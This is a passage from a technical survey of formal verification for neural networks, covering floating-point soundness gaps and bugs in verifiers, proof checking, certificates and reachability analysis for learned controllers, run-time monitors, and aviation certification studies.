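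The searches found contradictions in 82 of 320 cases, including at least one for every implementation on each dataset. For the implementation that uses the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, they found contradictions in 32 of 64 cases. Some of the other searches stopped because the verifier ran out of time, so more contradictions may exist.

The darkened images were at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove robust, so the result is weak evidence about images with more margin. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin.

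Jia and Rinard reject a safety margin as a solution, such as verifying a network at a radius of 0.1 but promising robustness only at 0.09999, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors by any amount. They built a network that magnifies these errors, which CROWN verified as robust, and found inputs that contradicted the result on all five implementations. A margin may be good enough for a network that its developer trained honestly, but it does not protect against a supplier who designs a network to pass verification.

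### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, even though the verifier itself uses rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware.

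The usual way to achieve theoretical soundness is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, shows what this does to the sum above:

| Order of additions | 64-bit result | Limits, rounded outwards |
|---|---|---|
| (2<sup>53</sup> + 1) + 1 | 2<sup>53</sup> | 2<sup>53</sup> to 2<sup>53</sup> + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2<sup>53</sup> | 2<sup>53</sup> + 2 | exactly 2<sup>53</sup> + 2 |

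Both pairs of limits contain the exact answer, so both calculations are theoretically sound. But a verifier that adds the ones first will give 2<sup>53</sup> + 2 as the only possible result, while a machine that adds in the other order will return 2<sup>53</sup>, which is outside the verifier's limits.

A practically sound verifier must allow for every order in which the hardware might add numbers. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, and more than 34 million ways to add ten. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that interval analysis and its variants are not practically sound, and they argue that practical soundness takes far more computation.

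Szász and colleagues also built networks that behave well under one kind of arithmetic and misclassify under another. Some of these networks respond to the precision of the numbers and others to the order of additions. The researchers tested several well-known verifiers against these attacks, and all of the verifiers were vulnerable.

These networks are deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. They matter most when a regulator or customer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network, because the supplier has a motive to exploit any difference between the machine that checks the network and the machine that runs it.

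### Mistakes in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers are also large programs with ordinary bugs. The annual competition can easily miss these bugs because nobody there checks the proofs. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of small transformers, and no entrant had a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

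Zhou and colleagues created a test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks, each with 10 to 75 inputs, to misclassify a few chosen inputs and resist attacks everywhere else. They then searched for the planted counterexamples with much stronger attacks than verifiers normally use, and kept the 206 that these attacks failed to find. Any verifier that declares one of these instances robust must be wrong. The benchmark also contains instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

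The test exposed false proofs by three well-known tools:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when they split on neurons, declared all ten planted instances robust on two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the patches always lie side by side without overlapping. Its developers have since fixed this.
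- The 2023 version of Marabou declared 29 of 30 planted instances robust on three networks. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi, but the cause is still unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither could read the transformers. Most networks in the benchmark exposed no false proofs, so the tools seem to be sound in most cases. More worryingly, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which came first and second in the 2025 competition, had the same bug. When two tools share a library, their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The α,β-CROWN team did not hide the problem, and its leader, Huan Zhang, co-authored the benchmark.

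In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed networks whose robustness follows from their design. In one construction, the first layers map the whole region of allowed inputs to a single point, so the later layers, however large, give the same output for every input in the region. In another, each layer shrinks any change to the input by a fixed factor, so after enough layers the change is too small to affect the classification.

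Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, and several wrongly reported that robust networks were not robust. Numerical tolerances caused many of these errors. For example, some tools failed when the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network is robust. These errors waste engineers' time but don't make an unsafe network look safe.

A separate test used radii slightly above the true limit, where a counterexample must exist. A popular verifier, which Troxell and colleagues do not name, wrongly declared networks robust at these radii because of a bug in how it handled conditions joined by "or". Robustness specifications usually need such conditions, because an input is a counterexample if the network assigns it to one wrong class, or another, and so on. The developers fixed the bug after Troxell and colleagues reported it.

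### Two counts of wrong answers in 2025

At the 2025 competition, the organisers found for the first time that some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results. With zero tolerance, a counterexample was valid only if it violated the specification on the organisers' own machine. With a small tolerance, it was also valid if it missed by no more than one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues give these numbers of wrong answers on the regular track, which include reported violations without a valid counterexample:

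| Tool | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox's errors are unsurprising, because it samples inputs instead of calculating sound bounds, and its "proved" verdicts are unsound by its own description. The other tools together gave 7 wrong answers with zero tolerance and 58 with the small tolerance.

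For every tool, the whole increase consists of supposed proofs, because a looser tolerance admits more counterexamples and each one can contradict a proof. Some of these proofs may still be correct in exact arithmetic. An input that misses by a millionth doesn't violate the property on the organisers' machine, though it may have on the machine that found it. Wu (2025) told entrants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the choice of tolerance changed only fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

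Two of the 2025 benchmarks had known answers. One was a version of SoundnessBench. The other encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did to prove that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas were satisfiable. The organisers plan to explore using known answers for scoring.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Tests can find bugs in a verifier but can't show that none are left. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a verifier correct would be close to infeasible because mature verifiers are complex libraries that run on several platforms. The verifier can instead output a proof of each result, which a much simpler program then checks.

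For a verifier that splits problems into cases, the proof is a tree with one branch per case. Each branch ends in a set of linear constraints that contradict each other, together with a list of multipliers that demonstrates the contradiction. Suppose a case requires y ≤ 2x, x ≤ 3 and 7 ≤ y. Multiplying these constraints by 1, 2 and 1 and adding them gives

y + 2x + 7 ≤ 2x + 6 + y

which simplifies to 7 ≤ 6, so the case is impossible. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

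*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker for a verifier's proofs. If rounding errors have led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at the end of some branch of the proof and the checker warns the user. A check can also fail when the conclusion is right and only the written proof is faulty, so the user can pass the failed branch to another solver.

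The checker must be reliable too. Marabou's was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including Farkas' lemma. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so the checker never has to round and can work with any solver.

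Only some verifiers produce proofs so far, and each needs its own extension to do so. The competition's organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Proof checking also catches only the verifier's errors, since the statement it confirms is still about a network with exact arithmetic.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that other researchers had formally proved correct. On networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, Murray found inputs that the certifier declared robust even though the running network classified a nearby input differently. The certified radii in these examples were far too small to matter in practice with 32-bit numbers, but some were large enough to matter with 16-bit numbers, which many chips use for speed.

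### Proofs about the arithmetic that actually runs

A verifier can account for the network's rounding errors as well as its own if it performs the same operations in the same order and rounds every bound outwards. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, which the network would also have to use, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports it. But the proof then applies to only one implementation, and switching to the Winograd method or to 16-bit numbers invalidates it or requires a new analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

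An operator can keep to one implementation by forcing the hardware to add in a fixed order, but *TAO* reports that this slows computation considerably and takes considerable engineering work. A verifier that allowed for any order would avoid both problems. Szász reported in February 2026 that his group had built one, but had not yet published it.

Researchers can also write the network as an ordinary program, usually in C, and verify it with its floating-point operations. This removes any doubt about what the computer will calculate, but it turns the problem into software verification, where the verifier must reason about every rounded operation.

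Integers avoid most of these difficulties because integer addition is exact in any order, provided the totals fit into the available digits. Jia and Rinard describe a related method for ordinary hardware. If all the values and weights in a layer are multiples of 1/16, every sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the hardware's error stays below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer on any machine. Verification of such networks can be both sound and complete, but in 2020 researchers knew much less about how to train them to be robust.

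Murray's own remedy keeps floating-point numbers and adds an allowance for their errors. The ordinary certificate, much like that of the 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier, requires the top class's lead over each rival to exceed L·ε, where L is the most the lead can change per unit of distance. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires the lead to cover that as well. The allowance depends heavily on the number format. A single 32-bit operation can be off by about 6 parts in 100 million, and a 16-bit one by about 5 parts in 10,000. Over a sum of 1,000 terms, the worst-case error is about 0.006% of the terms' combined size with 32 bits and about 50% with 16 bits.

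The allowance makes some certificates weaker, but Murray found that certification remained practical. A second version, for developers who certify a fixed set of test images before deployment, reduces this weakening by also running the network at higher precision. It was generally about as precise as ERAN, an established verifier, and many orders of magnitude faster.

The method covers fully connected ReLU networks and includes a check that no number grows too large for its format. It excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose rounding errors the theory does not model. Murray developed the theory with ChatGPT and used Claude Code to formalise it in about 9,000 lines for the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier that applies it is a Python program, which Murray audited but did not prove correct.

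## Learned controllers: proofs about a whole moving system

The ACAS Xu networks satisfied most of their open-loop properties and still steered aircraft into collisions, so a safety proof has to cover the physical system along with the network.

Researchers prove such closed-loop properties in two main ways. Reachability analysis calculates every state the system can enter during a limited period. A certificate function replaces a claim about all future time with a condition on a single step, which a verifier checks at every state.

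### Following every possible path

A one-dimensional version of an example in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both methods. An object at position x moves by 0.1u each step, and the controller chooses u = −x. The new position is therefore 0.9x, so the object approaches zero from any starting point.

If the object starts somewhere between −1 and 1, a reachability tool first bounds the controller's output, which also lies between −1 and 1, and then the next position. If it treats the two ranges as independent, it calculates that the next position lies between −1.1 and 1.1, but the true range is −0.9 to 0.9. After 20 steps the calculated range is ±6.7 and the true one is ±0.12, so the tool would report that the object might fly off when it has almost come to rest.

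Real tools avoid the worst of this by recording how the output depends on the state. They describe the state after each step as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small range for the remaining error. The error still tends to grow, because the error added in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Splitting the starting region into small boxes and following each one separately reduces the error but multiplies the work. Even a successful calculation covers only the period the tool followed.

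### Certificates for stability and safety

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. If every step lowers it, the system must eventually settle. In the example, V(x) = x² works because each step multiplies V by 0.81 wherever the object is. We can therefore prove that the object settles without tracing its path.

In general, let f(x) be the state one step after x, with the controller's action included, and let x* be the target state. A Lyapunov function proves that the system converges to x* from anywhere in a bounded region S if:

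- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in S
- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1
- f(x) is in S for every x in S

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)<sup>t</sup> times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero. For motion in continuous time, the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 away from the target, where f(x) is now the state's rate of change. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN to check this version. The extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an older solver, on the systems verified.

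A barrier function B proves safety, which doesn't require the system to settle anywhere. The conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0

If B starts at or below zero, it can never rise above zero, so the system never becomes unsafe. For a car approaching a wall, one choice is B = v²/(2a) − d, where v is the speed, a the deceleration its brakes can deliver and d the distance left. B is the stopping distance minus the distance left. Full braking reduces both by the same amount, so B stays constant.

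Ordinary network verifiers can check such conditions once someone has written the controller, the certificate and the physics as a single network. Kaulen and colleagues describe one such benchmark, cersyve, with nine control tasks of two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled the whole benchmark in 2025.

### A drone that returns to hovering

For most systems nobody knows a suitable certificate in advance, so researchers train one together with the controller. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, did this for a 2D quadrotor, a simulated drone with two rotors that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state consists of six numbers: the horizontal position x, the height y, the tilt θ, and the rate at which each is changing. If the rotors push with forces u₁ and u₂, the accelerations are:

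- sideways: −sin θ · (u₁ + u₂)/m
- upwards: cos θ · (u₁ + u₂)/m − g
- rotation: l(u₁ − u₂)/J

The drone's mass m is 0.486 kg, its arm length l is 0.25 m, its moment of inertia J is 0.00383, and g is 9.81. When the drone is tilted by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and its total thrust equals its weight, it accelerates sideways at roughly 1 metre per second squared. Each rotor can push with at most 1.25 times the drone's weight, and the controller chooses new forces every hundredth of a second.

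The controller is a ReLU network with eight neurons in each hidden layer. The Lyapunov function is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, where x is the vector of six state variables, ε is a small positive constant and R is a 6 × 6 matrix learned in training. V is zero at the hovering state and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that V falls and that the drone stays within the chosen limits.

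Yang and colleagues had already verified a controller for the same drone. They used an attack to find states where V failed to fall, trained on those states, and repeated this until the attack found no more. Training took about eight minutes, but the proof took 1.1 hours. They had penalized large weights to make verification easier, but they never calculated, during training, the bounds that the verifier would later need. Shi and colleagues think this omission is why such proofs are slow.

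Shi and colleagues put the verifier's bounds into the training loop, as Gowal and colleagues had done for image classifiers. An image classifier needs proofs only for small regions around individual photographs, whereas this proof had to cover every state within the limits. The procedure was:

1. Divide the six-dimensional box of permitted states into 46,336 smaller boxes.
2. For each one, use linear bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on how badly any state in it could violate the condition.
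3. Adjust the controller and R to lower these limits. Add a small penalty for violations found by an attack, and another if the region with a guarantee becomes too small. Without that last penalty, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.
4. Halve each box that remains unproved, along whichever dimension helps most, and continue.

Training ended with 29 million boxes, of which 95.6% needed no further splitting. α,β-CROWN started from these boxes and finished the proof in 49 seconds.

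Both teams also proved a harder version, in which the drone cannot observe its state directly. A lidar measures the distance to the ground along several beams, and a second network estimates the state from the readings. This model leaves out horizontal position, so the state has only four variables, but the verifier must also account for four possible estimation errors.

| | Training | Verification | Total | Volume of region proved |
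|---|---|---|---|---|
| State known, Yang and colleagues | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours | 1.24 hours | 3.29 |
| State known, Shi and colleagues | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 1.51 hours | 54.39 |
| Lidar, Yang and colleagues | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours | 9.02 hours | 6.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| Lidar, Shi and colleagues | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |

When the state is known, the newer method mostly shifts time from verification to training and takes slightly longer overall. Its advantage there is a region 16 times as large. With lidar, it also saves time.

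In the version with a known state, the box allows the drone to be up to 0.75 m from its target in each direction, at any tilt, moving at up to 4 metres per second along each axis and rotating at up to 3 radians per second. The proved region, from which the modelled drone returns to hovering and stays there, fills about 1% of this box. Even an ellipsoid that touches every face of a six-dimensional box fills at most 8% of it, so 1% is a better result than it sounds. The lidar result is much weaker. Its box allows a height error of only 10 cm, and the proved region fills about 0.1% of that box.

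A certificate is reliable only if its region was checked correctly. Yang and colleagues found that Junlin Wu and colleagues had confused the largest of several values with the smallest in the code for a rival method. As a result, the code checked a much smaller region than intended for one simulated aircraft. After Wu's team corrected the mistake, training for that aircraft no longer succeeded.

The annual network competition has a Lyapunov benchmark based on the same drone. The 2024 version, which Brix and colleagues describe, included the drone's own equations, with their sines and cosines. For 2025 the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The resulting model has six inputs and 275 parameters, about half a million times fewer than VGG16. Each task is to determine whether V falls throughout a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

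### What the 2026 control competition solved

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition without a ranking, covers systems that move in continuous time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its eighth round for neural controllers. Four reachability tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach builds on the methods of α,β-CROWN. These are the 12 benchmarks and the outcomes:

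| Benchmark | What the controller must do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | all four tools proved it |
| TORA | steady a cart on a spring by rotating a weight | three tools proved it for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | drive a simple car to a target within 10 s | three tools proved it |
| VerticalCAS | keep two aircraft's altitudes over 100 feet apart for ten steps | proofs for some starting speeds, violations for others |
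| Single pendulum | bring a pendulum near upright within 0.5 s and keep it there until 1 s | three tools proved it; immrax found a violation |
| Double pendulum | keep a two-part pendulum within limits | a proof for one controller, a violation for the other |
| Airplane | keep sideways position and orientation within limits for 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control | keep a rotating body out of an unsafe set of states for 3 s | three tools proved it |
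| Quadrotor | reach a given height and hold it, within 5 s | two tools proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | no tool settled it |
| Navigation | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | two tools proved it for both controllers |
| CartPole | balance a pole on a cart almost perfectly from 8 s to 10 s | CORA proved it from a smaller starting region |

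The tools settled ten of the 12, though they simplified VerticalCAS by fixing how the pilot responds to advice instead of allowing every permitted response. For CartPole, CORA shortened each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must follow 400 steps before the period that matters begins. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent steps loosened the bounds too much for most tools. They attribute the docking problem's difficulty to its non-linear speed limit. On that problem, the region CORA calculated also grew explosively over time, although the spacecraft looked stable in simulations.

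Proofs often depended on splitting the starting region into smaller pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach completed a proof only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower. The controller's training also made a large difference. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

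The results hardly changed from the previous year, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. JuliaReach became faster, cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues want larger ones in future rounds. But two of the current problems remain unsolved even though their networks are small, so size is evidently not the only obstacle.

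### Dimensions, cameras and physics

The number of state variables limits both methods, because both divide the state space into boxes. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor has twelve variables, but six of them start at exactly zero and the proof covers only five seconds. The Lyapunov proofs cover all future time, but neither team went beyond eight variables. Shi and colleagues suggest handling larger systems by splitting on values inside the network as well as on the state during training, but they leave this to future work.

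Controllers that steer by camera are much harder to verify, because the verifier needs to know which images each physical state can produce, and nobody has an exact formula for that. One of the competition's benchmarks is a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Its designers replaced the camera with a second network that generates the view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Kaulen and colleagues list the combined network at 203,000 parameters, but it has only four inputs, which keeps verification manageable. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the view from a real cockpit may differ from all of them.

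Even without a camera, a proof about a controller applies to a real drone only if the equations describe the drone accurately. The quadrotor equations include no wind, motor delay or sensor noise. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only in the starting conditions, and neither team reports flying a real drone with its controller. An earlier paper, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), used a neural network to approximate the drone's equations, as the 2025 benchmark does. A proof about the approximation carries over to the equations only if someone also bounds the difference between them.

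The single pendulum shows that a modelling choice can determine whether a controller meets its specification. The controller is supposed to choose a new force every 0.05 seconds and hold it in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled it that way and proved the specification. Immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails because the pendulum doesn't reach the required position in time.

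### Run-time monitors and proved fallbacks

If a controller is too large to verify, engineers can instead verify a simpler system around it. A run-time monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out. If the action could lead to a state the machine can't recover from, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback controller. The proof covers only the monitor, the fallback and the physics, so the learned controller can be any size.

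If the fallback for the car approaching a wall is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The monitor can't wait until only 40 metres remain, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next check. If checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared, it could travel another 2.0 metres and then need 40.8 to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever less than 42.8 metres remain. With that rule, the car never hits the wall, whatever the network does.

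The same idea applies to collision avoidance. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses sets of permitted advisories, with a proof that staying within them avoids a collision. A monitor could enforce such a set during flight by replacing any advisory outside it, so there would be no need to prove in advance that the network always stays within the set.

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers with safeguards on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, including mock dogfights within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team had fail-safes in place and that, according to a DARPA video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence that the combination of controllers and safeguards worked in those tests, but it does not prove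 that the fallback always works. In its statement, DARPA did not say how often the fail-safes intervened.

A monitor only helps if there is a safe fallback, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight can't. Sometimes it is also too late to recover by the time the monitor starts working. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the aircraft was too slow to escape even though it turned as soon as the intruder came within range, so a monitor with the same range would probably have been too late as well.

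The fallback also depends on physical assumptions. On ice, the car might decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would then need 100 metres to stop. If engineers assumed icy roads at all times, the monitor would brake constantly on dry ones.

Where a fallback controller does exist, a Lyapunov function marks out the states from which it provably recovers. The monitor has to keep the machine inside that region, which can sacrifice some of the learned controller's benefit. Yang and colleagues compared their drone controller with LQR, a classical method that would make a natural fallback, and LQR had the smaller proved region. A small verified network like the one Shi and colleagues trained could serve as the fallback for a much larger network and let it operate in more states than LQR would.

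I think the objection limits where monitors are useful but doesn't undermine the approach, since many machines do have a safe way to stop. A harder problem is that the monitor needs reliable measurements of the world. If the car measures its distance to the wall with radar, engineers can bound the measurement error and add that bound to the 42.8 metres. But if a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the monitor depends on the kind of component that nobody could verify.

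## Aircraft components: how far industry used the proofs

An aircraft maker can't sell a safety-related component until a regulator approves it, so aviation companies have more reason than most to want proofs about neural networks. They also have experience with proofs, since a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software lets them use formal methods as evidence about ordinary programs.

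The evidence a regulator expects for a component depends on the harm its failure could cause. Engineers give each component a design assurance level from A to E. A failure could be catastrophic at level A, would be minor at level D, and would have no effect on safety at level E.

### The gap that testing leaves

Certification of ordinary software relies on tracing every line of code to a requirement. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why neither check works for a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input also exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can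 reach 100% coverage.

Regulators therefore need other evidence that training has not introduced unwanted behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) divides the problem into how a network responds to inputs between its training examples, to small disturbances around those examples, and to inputs near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Aviation engineers call good behaviour under small disturbances "stability". Verification researchers call essentially the same property "local robustness", so existing verifiers suit this part of the problem best.

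### A network that estimates how long a bearing will last

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, tried formal verification on a network that estimates a part's remaining useful life. With a reliable estimate, an airline can replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. If the estimate is too high, the part may fail in use, and if it is too low, the airline throws away a good part.

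Collins submitted the problem to the annual verification competition, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces its description. The network has three versions, with 5,500 to 28,000 ReLU neurons. Each takes successive readings from several sensors and returns one number, the estimated remaining life. Collins trained all three on data about mechanical parts wearing out in flight.

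The specifications are of three types:

- **Robustness.** Take a set of readings from the test data and let between 2 and 16 of the values vary by 5% to 40%. The estimate must stay within set limits.
- **Monotonicity.** Shift readings by 5% to 20% in one direction. The estimate must move only the way it should, so that, for example, signs of more wear never lengthen the estimated life.
- **If-then.** Whenever the inputs lie within certain ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range.

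The robustness and monotonicity specifications here are local, because each concerns inputs near one test example. The if-then specifications cover whole ranges of operating conditions, so they are closer to what an engineer would write in a requirements document.

Current tools solve these problems fairly easily. In a sample of individual results from *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, tools settled each task in about 1 to 37 seconds, some with proofs and some with counterexamples. The specifications let only 2 to 200 inputs vary, far fewer than a photograph has, which probably explains much of the speed. The counterexamples don't necessarily mean the network is bad, because Collins deliberately varied the difficulty of the tasks. If several sensor readings change by 40%, the part's condition may really have changed, so perhaps the estimate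 should change too.

A requirement such as "small disturbances never change the estimate much" should hold for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each such global requirement with a local requirement for each point in the test data. They then combined a method that bounds the network's output with a simulation-based search for counterexamples.

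This makes the problem manageable, but the local proofs cover little of the input space. With ten inputs, a box that spans a tenth of each input's range fills one ten-billionth of the space. Sensor readings are not spread evenly, so the proofs cover a larger share of the readings that occur in practice, but nobody has established how large. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work both the experimental evidence for their reduction and a mathematical bound on its error.

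### What ForMuLA concluded

ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), used the same network as its test case and published its report in April 2023. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the evidence that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a training process.

According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help meet several key certification objectives by assessing a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. The project demonstrated this on the bearing network and used supporting statistical methods to check data quality. EASA concluded that the tools need further development before they can scale to networks with many inputs, and the report does not recommend any particular tool.

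Collins stood to gain from a favourable result. Cofer, who works there, says one goal of the project was to establish formal methods as a way to meet EASA's objectives, which would position Collins as a technical leader. But the conclusion is modest enough to be credible, and EASA's next project reached a similar one.

That project, MLEAP, ran for two years and used ForMuLA's results. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and a company called Numalis carried it out. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, published in May 2024, compare formal methods with statistical and empirical ones. Their assessment of formal methods is as follows:

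| What needs checking | Are formal methods suitable? |
|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | no, because it is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained network | yes |
| Stability of the version installed on the aircraft | yes |
| Bias and variance | not really |
| Robustness in unusual cases | together with statistical methods |
| Relevance (which inputs drive an answer) | together with empirical assessment |
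| Reachability (which states a system can enter) | yes; the other methods are unsuitable |

Belkacem and colleagues add that current tools can verify mostly local properties, except on some networks with few inputs. They recommend combining all three kinds of method. The table records their judgement before the experiments, and Numalis sells formal analysis, so there is more reason to doubt the positive entries than the negative ones.

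In one of its objectives, EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its test data. Local proofs can't provide this limit because they cover only inputs close to known examples. MLEAP tried statistical bounds instead, which were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

### Airbus's braking-distance network

Airbus has studied surrogates, which are neural networks that replace slow calculations on board. One estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to stop, so that a system can warn the pilots to abandon a landing if the runway is too short.

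If the network underestimates the landing distance, the aircraft could run off the end of the runway, whereas an overestimate may lead to an unnecessary second approach. The network should therefore never give a shorter distance than the calculation it replaces. A simple method is for engineers to train it normally, find the worst underestimate they can, say 60 metres, and add that distance to every estimate. But a single bad case then lengthens all the other estimates. Airbus researchers, who had 544,000 training examples, proposed including an estimate of the added distance in the training penalty, so that training would keep it small.

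Samples can't show that the network never underestimates the braking distance between them, so the problem suits a verifier. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk Urban gave at Airbus, explained the methods on a toy network with 12 ReLUs. Its six inputs are the aircraft's weight and speed, the temperature, altitude, wind and runway slope. The question was whether the estimated distance always stays below a runway length of 2,500 when each scaled input lies between −1 and 1.

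Interval bounds can't prove this. They allow a distance of up to 5,586, so the verifier raises a false alarm, even though the longest distance the network can return for these inputs is about 1,864. As in the earlier worked examples, the intervals don't capture how the neurons depend on one another, so Urban switched to tighter, symbolic bounds.

Airbus's later work uses a local specification. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lets each input vary by 5% and requires the output to stay between lower and upper limits that depend on the original input. She presents this as a way to show the absence of unintended behaviour, which the planned international standard for machine learning in aviation will require. Airbus has also studied local stability in a surrogate model that predicts 81 stress values from 216 loads on an aircraft. These specifications prevent erratic estimates, but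 a network that meets them can still consistently underestimate braking distance.

### A Boeing network that turned the wrong way

In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues from Imperial College London and Boeing checked two of Boeing's neural-network systems. They used a verifier called Venus to find the conditions under which the systems operate safely, and counterexamples where they don't.

A later study by Cofer, Cong Liu and Boeing's Denis Osipychev gives more detail about what can go wrong. They used the verifier Marabou on a network that steers an aircraft around another one and back to its route. Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table of known advice, this one learned by trial and error in a simulator. It had also flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

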